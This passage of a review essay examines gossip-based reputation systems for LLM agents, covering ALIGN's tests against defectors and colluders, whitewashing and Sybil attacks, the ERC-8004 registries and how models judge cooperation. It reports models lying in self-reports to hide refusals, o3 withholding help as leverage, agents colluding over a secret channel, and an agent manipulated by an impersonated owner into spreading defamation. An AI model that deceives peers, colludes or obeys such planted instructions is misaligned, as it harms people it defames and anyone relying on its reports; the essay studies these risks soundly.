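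*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) supports part of Zhu and colleagues' account. Models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. Beforehand, they read either that a questionnaire had rated the partner cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. Among older models without built-in reasoning, a good reputation raised cooperation from 33 to 59 per cent. The reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 relied more than the older models on the partner's reputation and conduct, and less on pictures of its facial expressions. Unlike the older models, they almost always cooperated in a game where cooperating always gave the higher payoff. However, some but not all of them defected in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, much as in Affonso's survey. Because the same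 two players met in every round, the experiments mainly tested direct reciprocity.

Some chat models do seem to cooperate whatever happens. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models in a prisoner's dilemma with reasoning switched off. Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3-12B cooperated at least 99.9 per cent of the time, whether they were shown no past rounds or 80. But GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 99 per cent when it was shown one past round to 25 per cent when it was shown 80, so switching off reasoning does not guarantee cooperation.

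*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) presents the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' account. It analysed 8,807 private thoughts that agents wrote over 45 runs in a setting where they lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often withheld help on purpose and used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, although the environment contained no market. An agent that refuses only when it would lose too much by helping would have no reason to withhold help here. The model may have treated help as something to trade, which can be sensible when others will give something in return but wastes everyone's time when they have nothing to offer.

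All eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or 2025, and there seems to be no published test of ALIGN on the models that differed most in Affonso's survey. Claude Opus 4.6 would be useful to test because it often cooperates even when nobody can punish it for defecting. If it also helped strangers without gossip, despite instructions to be selfish, gossip could do little to increase its cooperation.

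## Defectors, colluders and liars in the group

ALIGN's ordinary groups contained no agents that set out to cheat. Zhu and colleagues also tested ALIGN against malicious entrants that tried to exploit or mislead the others. A defector that never spoke received little help. With most models, two colluders earned less than the honest agents. When donors could describe their own actions, cooperation collapsed with three of the eight models.

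### A defector that stays silent

In the simplest test, one agent refused to help any recipient and wrote no messages. Its victims reported the refusals, mostly in negative tones, and donors helped it less than they helped others. Zhu and colleagues give this result only in a chart whose scale ends at about 40 per cent, so the defector cannot have received help much more often than that with any model. Agents in the ordinary groups received help 60 to 100 per cent of the time.

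The chart shows a lower average after 30 encounters with the defector than after 8. In the usual game of nine agents, each pair meets only once, so no agent can have more than eight encounters. Zhu and colleagues do not explain how they reached 30. If they enlarged the group, donors could judge the defector only by gossip. If they let the same agents meet again, donors could also remember how the defector had treated them, and the test would partly measure direct reciprocity.

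The average rate at which a defector has received help can be lower after 30 encounters than after 8 even if donors have not become stricter. Suppose the defector alternates between the donor and recipient roles, its first donor helps because nobody has complained yet, and every later donor refuses. After 8 encounters, it has received help on one of its four turns as recipient (25 per cent), and after 30, on one of 15 (7 per cent).

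The defector's silence also made it easy to punish. In ALIGN the recipient reports on the donor, so nobody else learns when a donor refuses a silent defector. The donor saves a unit and keeps its good record. The test therefore avoids the problem of justified defection, which is where Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium proof fails. Even a truthful defector would be harder to punish if it reported every refusal, because readers would have to check its own record to see that the donors had good reason.

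### Two colluders

In the harder test, two attackers refused everyone, praised each other and falsely accused the honest agents of misconduct. If they are two of nine agents, their slander can reach most of the group. Each honest agent acts as donor to four of its eight partners, so about 79 per cent of honest agents will have at least one attacker among those four, and about 21 per cent will have both.

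It is less clear how the colluders could praise each other. Under the usual rules, they would meet once and only the recipient would write a report, so at most one could praise the other. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they changed the rules.

Zhu and colleagues measured success by the utility gap, the average payoff of the honest agents minus that of the colluders. They report a positive gap for most models. They say capable agents compare reports, discount invented criticism and help the colluders less. This result also appears only in a chart, and the text does not name the models without a positive gap. In their conference slides, they claim a positive gap without the word "most".

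A positive gap is an easy standard to meet. Take seven honest agents and two colluders who play the usual 36 encounters, and suppose the honest agents always help one another. Let h be the share of encounters in which an honest donor helps a colluder. On average:

- An honest agent receives 15 points from three honest donors, pays 3 to help three honest recipients and pays h to a colluder, which leaves 12 − h.
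- A colluder is the recipient of an honest donor 3.5 times, so it earns 17.5h.

The gap is therefore 12 − 18.5h, so honest agents could help the colluders in almost two-thirds of encounters (h ≈ 0.65) and still come out ahead. Complete ostracism would produce a gap of about 12 points, but the scale of Zhu and colleagues' chart runs only from −6 to 8. If the group and the number of encounters were the usual ones, the honest agents must have kept helping the colluders some of the time or helped one another less.

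The gap does not distinguish between these outcomes, but a measure of damage to the whole group would. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues use one in *The Subtle Art of Defection*. They put uncooperative agents into a group that manages a shared resource and measure, among other things, how long the group survives.

Zhu and colleagues scripted their colluders. *Colosseum* (2026) instead gave some agents in a joint task a secret channel to test whether models would collude of their own accord. Most models showed a tendency to collude, but often only "on paper", meaning they planned to collude in text and then chose actions that did little harm. This is less reassuring for a system based on gossip, where a false message does harm even if no action follows it.

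### How a listener can check a report

An agent's own experience is a weak check on gossip in the donation game. No pair meets twice, so a donor has never dealt with the recipient it has to judge. It can only learn from experience about the agents that wrote the reports.

An agent's best evidence of lying is what others write about it. If A helped X and X announces that A refused, A knows that X is lying. If X refused A, A also has reason to doubt Y's praise of X, though X may really have helped Y. But A is a donor only four times in the game, so it can check at most four reports with certainty. It also cannot tell the others about X's lie, because only recipients post messages in the standard version.

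For everything else, a listener has to weigh one report against another. Suppose B has helped three recipients, D, X and Y. D reports this truthfully, but the colluders X and Y say that B refused. B is now a recipient, and its next donor reads the three reports.

A donor that counts reports finds two hostile and one favourable, so it refuses and B loses 5 points. A donor that weighs the reporters' records can reach a different conclusion. Suppose it starts with even odds that B is an agent that helps, and each reporter is right with probability r. A favourable report multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r), and a hostile one divides them by the same amount.

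| What the donor believes about the reporters | Odds that B helps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right 80% of the time | 4/(4 × 4) | 20% |
| D is right 90% of the time, X and Y 50% | 9/(1 × 1) | 90% |
| D is right 90% of the time, X and Y 80% | 9/(4 × 4) | 36% |
| The same, but X and Y count as one source | 9/4 | 69% |

Weighing reports by their senders' records protects B only when the colluders have poor records, and they could earn good ones by telling the truth about everyone except B. If D's record is 90 per cent accurate, the donor turns against B once X and Y each pass 75 per cent. The donor would do better to notice that X and Y always agree and count their reports as one, but three or four messages in a log are weak evidence of a pattern.

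A similar method works on tasks where somebody can mark the answers. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that weights each agent's output by a credibility score learned from its performance on earlier questions. A gossiping group has no marked answers to learn from, because only the donor and the recipient know what happened between them. *MiniRep* (2026) raises another objection to basing reputation on results. When models debate a question, hostile agents can fake a consensus or press others to conform, producing a wrong answer that looks reasonable, and the attackers then get credit for it. MiniRep's method therefore also assesses the quality and risk of each new proposal, and limits the influence of groups of clones.

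### Donors that report on themselves

Zhu and colleagues also ran a version in which donors could describe their own actions to the group, truthfully or not, alongside the recipients' reports. They measured honesty as the share of rounds in which the donor's account was true. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many refusals donors concealed, on the assumption that no donor falsely claimed to have refused.

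| Model | Cooperation, ordinary gossip | Cooperation with self-reports | Honesty | Refusals concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | none to conceal |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | about half |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | 34% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% | 65% |
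| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | nearly all |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% | 64% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation with most models, and five of the eight did cooperate more than 70 per cent of the time. But average cooperation fell from 86 to 58 per cent. The honesty figures also overstate how honest some models are, because a donor that helps has no reason to lie. GPT-4o Mini was honest in 91 per cent of rounds, but it seems to have lied about almost every refusal, much as Llama did.

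In theory, self-reports should make no difference. A donor that refused to help would claim to have helped, so readers learn nothing from a donor's claim and can rely on the recipient's report instead. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated almost as if self-reports made no difference. A Qwen3 donor, however, refused to help and claimed to have cooperated. It expected the recipient to contradict its self-report but thought readers might be unsure whom to believe, which gave it a reason to expect that refusing would go unpunished.

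Zhu and colleagues call this strategy short-sighted because the models that lied most also earned least, and Qwen3's groups earned nothing. However, every agent in those groups ran the same model, so the result shows only that widespread lying ruins a group. Testing whether a single liar would do worse than its honest neighbours would require groups that mix liars with honest agents.

### Attacks that ALIGN has not faced

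All the attackers in these tests defected from their first turn. Zhu and colleagues did not test agents that help until others trust them and then defect or lie. Such agents would do the most damage to listeners that weigh records, as the example of B shows. They also did not test attackers that join after the group has settled, although a newcomer has no record for anyone to check.

Zhu and colleagues also did not include more than two attackers at once. Studies of other tasks have included far more, with results that depend heavily on the task. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that groups of seven LLM agents kept their consensus on school mathematics problems with as many as six malicious members. Classical fault-tolerance theory guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of members are faulty, which allows two out of seven. An honest agent can recognise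 a wrong answer by working through the mathematics problem itself, however many others endorse that answer, but it cannot establish by reasoning alone whether B helped X.

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) tested its own system, RAPS, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with up to three hostile agents in five giving misleading arguments. RAPS kept its accuracy high, and it did better with a reputation component than without. A rival system relied on a central controller, and its accuracy fell from 84.3 to 13.7 per cent when the controller was the one hostile agent in five. This supports decentralisation, although the evidence for reputation again comes from a task with right answers.

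Hostile agents can also do harm without convincing anyone. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) tested groups that had to agree on a number proposed by an honest member, with a controlled share of hostile members. When groups failed, it was usually because they never reached agreement, and only rarely because they adopted a bad value. A gossiping group could fail similarly if contradictory reports left donors so unsure of everyone that they stopped helping.

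Another gap concerns messages that try to change how the model reading them behaves, rather than lie about conduct as ALIGN's colluders did. ALIGN copies the whole log into every prompt, so one such message would reach every agent. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives an example of how easily an agent can be used to spread slander. A researcher posed as an agent's owner, described an invented emergency that included defamatory claims about a person, and asked the agent to spread the news. The agent emailed its full mailing list and others, and tried to publish a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

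This single demonstration doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, but it exposes a weakness in judging reports by who makes them. The agent that spread the slander was not malicious and might have had an excellent record, which would have made the false claims more credible. The researchers got the idea from an earlier failed attack, during which agents shared knowledge with one another and acted on it without being told to. They describe that behaviour as both positive and potentially risky, since the same channel carries warnings and slander.

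Each ALIGN group ran a single model, so a lie that deceives one agent will probably deceive them all. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) suggests that mixed groups are safer. It measured how often honest agents in a debate abandoned a correct answer under pressure from a hostile one. In every setting, the group ended with fewer such errors when it included an honest agent from a different model family. Part of the improvement may come from having another honest agent, whatever its model.

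### When the group excludes an innocent agent

A group that believes every accusation will punish agents that have done nothing wrong, even when there is no attacker. Zhu and colleagues show two false reports written by models that nobody had told to lie. In one, Jack refused to help Luke, and Luke, running Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, thanked Jack for cooperating. In the other, Jack helped Kate, and Kate, running Qwen3, announced that Jack had defected and advised everyone to stop helping him. Neither Luke nor Kate had anything to gain, so these reports look more like mistakes than deception.

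Zhu and colleagues do not count such errors, but their figures on tone suggest that false accusations are rare. In the ordinary donation game, chat models praised 97.6 per cent of donors that helped, and reasoning models praised 99.4 per cent. They described some of the remaining helpful donors neutrally rather than critically.

Even rare mistakes add up if bad marks are permanent. Suppose that 2 per cent of reports on helpful donors wrongly accuse them of refusing. An agent that always helps has an 8 per cent chance of a false mark after four donations and an even chance after 35. In a long game, nearly everyone would eventually have a bad reputation. If donors waited for two bad reports before refusing, the chance of wrongly losing help after four donations would fall to 0.2 per cent, but a real defector might collect help for longer. The rule also protects only against independent mistakes,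 because two colluders can supply both reports.

The harm from a false accusation depends on whether the accused agent can restore its reputation. Agents alternate roles, so a falsely accused donor becomes a recipient in the next round and loses 5 points before it can act. Under simple standing, it can then regain good standing by helping, which limits the loss to those 5 points. In Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium strategy, marks are permanent, so the agent loses about 200 points at γ = 0.99. It also has no further reason to help anyone, so it starts defecting.

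The systems tested so far differ in what they allow:

- ALIGN never deletes a message, but its agents do not have to follow the permanent rule. Kate's false report recommended refusing Jack only "until he demonstrates a willingness to reciprocate", so Jack could win back his reputation by helping someone who reported it truthfully.
- In RepuNet, an excluded agent can regain a link after a good encounter, but that encounter may never come, because Ren and colleagues let agents seek out partners with good reputations.
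- In the donor game of Vallinder and Hughes, where software keeps the record and nobody can make a false accusation, one generous gift replaces a bad record.

Like Ren and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues did not measure wrongful exclusion or recovery from it. An experiment could test for both by inserting a single false accusation into an otherwise honest group and following the accused agent's payoffs. Zhu and colleagues do warn that such systems could unfairly ostracise individuals or spread defamation, and they call for ways to verify what agents report.

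A right of reply would be a modest step in this direction. ALIGN's standard version gives the accused no way to answer, but the version with self-reports does. However, a guilty donor would claim to have helped just as an innocent one would, and several models concealed most of their refusals. A reply is therefore much more useful if the donor can attach proof, such as a receipt signed by the recipient.

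If one good report is enough for the group to forgive a defector, a single colluder can restore the defector's reputation by lying. Two colluders that rarely meet can do this for each other only occasionally, but a party that controlled many identities could do it as often as it liked.

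## Newcomers and cheap identities

In the donor game, RepuNet and ALIGN, every agent kept one name throughout. On an open network, an agent may be able to drop a bad reputation by returning under a new name, which is called whitewashing. A group therefore has to decide how to treat agents with no record, which could be honest newcomers or returning cheats. Donors who help such agents also help the cheats among them, but if donors refuse, honest newcomers struggle to get started, and a new group in which nobody has a record may never begin to cooperate.

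Nowak and Sigmund's winning strategy and the gossip strategy of Zhu and colleagues both help newcomers, so whitewashers could exploit either.

### What a new name is worth

Suppose donors help newcomers, agents can change names freely, and each donation gives the recipient 5 points (b = 5) and takes 1 from the donor (c = 1). A cooperator earns 4 points over one turn as recipient and one as donor. An agent that accepts help, refuses to give and returns under a new name earns 5. It can repeat this indefinitely, whatever others report about its old names.

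Charging for names can remove the gain from whitewashing. Each refusal saves the agent 1 point but forces it to buy a new name, so whitewashing earns less than cooperating once a name costs more than 1 point. At a price of 1.5, a whitewasher earns 3.5 points per pair of turns, while a cooperator pays once and earns 4 from then on. If agents discount the future, the price must exceed c/γ, which is 2 points at γ = 0.5, because they buy the new name one round after refusing. No price deters an agent that refuses on its last turn and then leaves for good.

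The fee also applies to honest newcomers. It takes 1.5 of the 40 points an agent earns over ten pairs of turns, but 1.5 of the 4 points it earns if it stays for only one pair. If b were only 2, an agent staying for one pair would earn 1 point before the fee, so it would do better to stay away.

Alternatively, the group can make newcomers give before they receive. A whitewasher then has to help somebody under each new name before anyone helps it, so it gives as often as it receives and gains nothing. A newcomer loses nothing under this rule if its first turn is as a donor. If its first turn is as a recipient, it misses a benefit of 5 points while the donor keeps 1 point, so the group loses 4.

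The rule needs two additions. Observers must not mark donors for refusing newcomers, or the problem of justified defection returns. Newcomers must also help one another, or nobody in a new group would ever receive anything. A cheat can exploit this by taking help from other newcomers. If a share n of donors are new, the cheat earns 5n points per pair of turns. This exceeds a cooperator's 4 points only when more than four-fifths of donors are new, so the rule is weakest just after a group forms.

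A group also can't punish as severely when new names are easy to get. With permanent marks and γ = 0.99, an agent with a bad record loses about 200 points, but if it can get a new name for 1.5 points, it can avoid most of that loss. This helps both agents that the group has wrongly excluded and real defectors.

### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked how much cooperation a large group can sustain when players can easily change their names. In their model, players meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. This is the two-sided donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players, so players stay for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can see the full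 history of every name, so the model leaves out false reports. But a player can change its name for free, and nobody can then tell it from a newcomer.

With fixed names, the group can sustain full cooperation if players defect for one period against anyone who broke the rules in the period before. With free names, a cheat can escape this punishment by returning as a newcomer. Grim trigger would deter the cheat in theory, but a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation permanently. Threatening to defect for only a few periods is milder, but it fails in large groups. If 1,000 players each slip 1 per cent of the time, about ten slip in every period, so the punishment never stops.

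Friedman and Resnick propose a strategy called "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with everyone. Established players cooperate with one another but defect against newcomers with probability q. Everyone defects against a player who breaks these rules, so that player does best to take a new name and start again as a newcomer.

To deter cheating, q must be large enough to outweigh the 1 point that a cheat gains. The cheat is still in the group next period with probability 1 − α. If it meets an established player who defects, it gets −1 instead of 1 and so loses 2 points. If it meets another newcomer, it loses the 1 extra point that it could have taken under its old name. In a large group without errors, the gain and the expected loss are equal when

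(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = 1, or q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If players stay for ten periods on average, α is 0.1 and q is about 58 per cent. A newcomer then loses about 1.05 points on average in its first period and later recovers half of that from other newcomers. Its net loss is 1/(2 − α), or about 0.53 points out of the 10 it would have earned under full cooperation. With b = 5 and c = 1, refusal hurts newcomers more, so a q of about 24 per cent is enough, and the net loss is about 2 per cent of earnings.

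Friedman and Resnick also prove that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large group where players sometimes make mistakes. When players can freely take new names, established players must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that they would not gain by cheating and starting again. The group has to create this difference by treating newcomers worse in general. Punishing newcomers only after somebody has cheated would not work, because in a large group somebody defects by mistake in almost every period, and one more defection barely changes what happens next. The most efficient way to treat newcomers worse is for established players to defect against them, because established players then gain part of what newcomers lose.

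Half a point is a small loss for an agent that stays a long time. But if players stay for fewer than about 2.6 periods on average, the formula gives a q above 1, so even defecting against every newcomer would not deter cheating. Agents created for a single task could be in this position. Small groups can do better by imposing dues only after a period in which someone defected. In a group of 20 with a 1 per cent error rate, about four periods in five would pass without an accidental defection, so most newcomers would owe no dues.

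### Many names at once

A whitewasher uses its names one after another, while a Sybil attacker uses many at the same time to outvote or mislead the rest. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that a large network of strangers cannot prevent this in practice unless a central authority certifies who is who. In the paper's model, computers know one another only through messages, so without such an authority they can either test a name directly or rely on other members to vouch for it.

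A direct test could be a puzzle that takes up most of a small computer's capacity. But a party with 100 times the computing power of the weakest member can solve 100 puzzles at once and pass as 100 members. The tests also have to run at the same time, because otherwise even a small computer could pass them one after another and collect any number of identities.

Vouching fails in a similar way. If members accept any name that five accepted names vouch for, an attacker with five accepted names can get any number of others accepted. It may not need those five to start. If 100 honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker with one small computer can present a different name to each of 20 groups of five. Each group vouches for the name it tested, and everyone accepts all 20.

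Counting reports about conduct fails for the same reason. One attacker can supply all the bad reports donors require before refusing an agent. Weighing reports does not help either if the listener trusts every reporter equally. For example, a listener might start with even odds that an agent helps others and believe that each reporter is right 80 per cent of the time. If ten invented names then praise a defector and nine honest agents complain about it, the listener ends up 80 per cent sure that the defector helps others. A fee high enough to stop whitewashing may not stop these false reports, because an attacker can reuse the same names against every later listener.

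Douceur also warns that some systems depend on a central authority without acknowledging it. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses, for example, relies on the bodies that allocate those addresses.

### ERC-8004, a public registry for agents

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed registries through which agents from different organisations could find and assess one another. The proposal is for Ethereum, a blockchain, or public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. Singh (2026) writes that its authors came from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. It has three parts:

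- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients.
- The Validation Registry stores the results of independent checks, such as another party running the same job again.

In an earlier revision of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could score it from 0 to 100. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployed version accepts feedback from any account except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. The feedback is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and may link to a file with proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw feedback but cannot erase it. Anyone can attach a response, so an accused agent can reply, which it cannot do in ALIGN's standard version.

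An agent's number is also a token that its owner can transfer, so a cheat could buy a name with a good record. But an owner that can sell a good name when it leaves has a reason to behave well until then, a point Friedman and Resnick credit to Tadelis.

The Ethereum proposal acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputations of fake agents, even when agents must authorise feedback. It says the registry's contribution is to make feedback public in a common format, and it expects others to build systems that rate the reviewers. In effect, this decentralises scorekeeping but leaves each user to deal with Sybil attacks.

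The identity and reputation registries have operated on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, but the standard is not final. 0G Labs (2026) listed it as a draft in July, and *AgentValve* (2026) still called it a proposed standard in October. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed Validation Registry on any of the main networks they studied up to 13 May 2026. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) excluded that registry because it held too little data.

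### What the registries contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
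| Median cost of giving feedback once | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents offer no service, and almost no feedback comes with evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Scores are also easy to manipulate. Among labels that use a scale of 0 to 100, a single perfect rating lifts the median agent's average above 90. The deployed registry does not limit ratings to that scale, so one extreme value can shift an average much further. The most-rated agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

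Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as Sybils when their accounts received their first money from the same source. This does not prove that the accounts share an owner, since a company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. The largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing. Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, flagged reviews had typically raised scores by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so the flagged reviewers were not always trying to promote the agents they rated.

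So far, little money depends on these scores. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70. That is still 259 times the cost of moving its score, although they did not establish whether manipulation had caused anyone a loss. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of Ethereum, found that agents rarely gave one another feedback. The registries therefore show how easily people or scripts can fill an open reputation system with worthless reviews, but little about how LLM agents would use a reliable one.

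### Deposits, certificates and trusted reporters

An agent could pay a deposit when it registers and lose it for misconduct. An honest newcomer eventually gets its money back, which makes a deposit fairer than a fee. However, Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit, unlike a fee, requires a central authority to decide what counts as misconduct. In the official discussion of *ERC-8004*, one commenter suggested that agents should put up money for each identity and risk losing it if clients report them. But if reports alone decide, an attacker with enough fake clients can make an honest agent lose its deposit. Software can enforce the rules without a judge only when a breach leaves proof, as when an agent signs two contradictory statements, and a refusal to help usually leaves no proof.

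Deposits are also a weaker barrier to Sybil attacks than fees. Ten thousand names at $1 each tie up $10,000, but an attacker that gets the money back after a week loses only about $10 in interest at 5 per cent a year. A fee of $1 per name would cost it the full $10,000. But owners differ in how much they can afford, so a fee that deters rich ones may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick give an example with α = 0.1 in which rich players care about money a hundredth as much as poor ones. The fee would have to exceed about 111 to deter the rich from cheating, but a poor player can earn only about 10 in its whole time in the group, so it would never join.

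Tying each identity to a person or firm counters both whitewashing and Sybil attacks and lets the group trust newcomers from the start. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary check who people are and certify one name per person in each community. Members then distrust anyone without a certificate. The intermediary can use a blind signature, a cryptographic method, to certify a name without seeing it, so it knows who has a certificate but not which name belongs to whom.

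This brings back a central authority, but its role is limited to deciding who may have a name. Members can still observe, record and judge conduct themselves. However, the authority can exclude people unfairly or issue extra names to its friends, and anyone without the right documents cannot join. For LLM agents, the certificate would have to belong to the owner, because software is easy to copy. A firm with a thousand agents would then have one reputation to protect, but its record may be a poor guide to how its agents will behave next. An AI developer in the discussion of *ERC-8004* noted that the registered identity does not include the language model, so an owner can replace the model and keep the reputation.

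Giving more weight to reporters with good records needs no central authority, but an attacker can build up good records for fake names by having them praise one another. Requiring proof of payment makes this only slightly more expensive, since an attacker that pays itself loses only the transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds, which would work until attackers learned to fund each name separately.

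A stronger defence starts from the agents that each listener already trusts. *AgentValve* describes a network in which honest agents limit how much trust they extend to others, and an attacker cannot raise those limits by inventing names. If honest agents extend $10 of trust to an attacker, a thousand fake names that the attacker invents must share that $10. Another proposal from Ethereum also relies on each agent's own endorsements, and lets an agent reject another even if others endorse it.

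This protection disadvantages newcomers because nobody vouches for them yet. Their complaints also count for little, so an established agent could cheat them with little risk to its reputation. When listeners trust different sets of reporters, the disagreements that undermined cooperation in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations can return.

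## How language models judge good and bad conduct

Listeners that trust the same reporters can still draw opposite conclusions from one report. If A refuses to help B, a known defector, one listener may approve and another may think worse of A. Theorists choose the norm by which their simulated players judge such cases. Researchers have to infer a language model's norm from its judgements, because nobody chooses it. The praise and criticism in ALIGN's messages do not reveal this norm, because recipients were describing how a donor had treated them, and the hard case is judging how a donor treats a defector.

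Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on that case in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*. They were interested in people who ask a chatbot what to think of someone, but the same judgements matter when LLM agents assess one another.

### From verdicts to a norm

In each scenario, a recipient whom the model previously considered good or bad asks a donor for help, and the donor helps or refuses. In one version, the recipient needs money to eat and helping would cost the donor money. The model then has to call the donor "good" or "bad". Pires and colleagues produced 43,200 scenarios by combining five wordings, 16 names from four world regions, nine settings, both reputations and both actions. The model's norm is the share of "good" verdicts for each of the four combinations of reputation and action. A model that followed simple standing perfectly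 would call the donor good in every case except when the donor refused to help a good recipient.

The scenarios leave out the donor's own record, so they cannot show whether a model applies a norm such as consistent standing, which did best in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge, mainly when the donor had refused to help or the scenario did not spell out the costs and benefits. Pires and colleagues dropped these answers, so both models' scores cover only the scenarios each one judged. In a working reputation system, an abstention would leave the donor's reputation unchanged, as the staying norm prescribes when the recipient is bad. In the model of Sasaki and colleagues, discriminating donors take over from a wider range of starting populations under staying than under image scoring, simple standing or stern judging. But a judge that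 also abstained when a donor refused to help a good recipient would let defectors keep their good reputations.

### Agreement about good recipients, disagreement about bad ones

The table shows how often ten of the models judged the donor good.

| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3.0% |
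| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 14.5% | 99.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72.3% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 2.5% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 2.5% | 62.0% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96.1% | 0% | 46.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 83.5% |

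Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. Llama 2 7B was the exception, since it approved of almost everything. Fifteen of the 21 models also approved of helping a bad recipient more than 95 per cent of the time. The models differed most over refusing a bad recipient, with approval ranging from under 1 per cent to over 80 per cent.

Pires and colleagues found that most model families moved from image scoring towards simple standing as their models became larger and newer. Part of this change is greater tolerance of refusal in general. GPT-4o approved of refusing a bad recipient 37 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it also approved of refusing a good one 17 points more often. By contrast, DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, approved of refusing a bad recipient more often than DeepSeek V3 did (68 against 30 per cent) but approved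 of refusing a good one less often (3 against 14 per cent).

These percentages determine whether a donor gains by refusing to help a defector. Suppose that b = 5 and c = 1, that everyone accepts the model's verdict, and that donors help only agents in good standing. Refusing saves the donor 1 point. If helping would have been more likely to earn the donor a good verdict, refusing also loses it 5 points times the difference in probability. Refusing is therefore the better choice only if that difference is below 20 percentage points.

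With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge, the difference is 82 points, and with GPT-4o it is 31, so donors do better by helping defectors. This is true of 17 of the 21 models. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 reward donors both for helping good recipients and for refusing bad ones, although Grok 2 comes close at 22 points. Llama 2 7B excuses so many refusals that donors do best by refusing everyone.

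### What the verdicts do to a population

Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 players who all adopted one model's verdicts. Some always helped, some never did, and some helped only recipients they considered good. Players tended to copy those who earned more. They failed to deliver 1 per cent of the help they intended and misremembered 1 per cent of reputations.

When b = 5c and everyone shared the same opinions, stern judging produced cooperation in about 96 per cent of encounters, simple standing in 75 per cent and image scoring in 51 per cent. Shunning, which approves only of helping a good recipient, produced 24 per cent because anyone who met a bad recipient became bad too. Most of the language models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B, which comes closest to stern judging, did best. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 also supported a lot of cooperation,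 even though neither follows a recognisable norm. One of them passes the 20-point threshold and the other almost does, which helps to explain this result.

When players did not share their opinions through gossip, the order reversed. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B fell almost to zero, and only norms close to image scoring, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, sustained moderate cooperation. An observer using image scoring doesn't need an opinion of the recipient to judge the donor, so two observers who disagree about the recipient can still agree about the donor.

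The simulation may exaggerate private disagreement between users of the same model, because it treats a score of 50 per cent as a separate coin toss for each observer. But in the experiment, Pires and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer, and verdicts varied with the names, wording and setting. So two observers who described the same encounter in the same words and had the same opinion of the recipient would usually receive the same verdict.

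### Instructions to the judge

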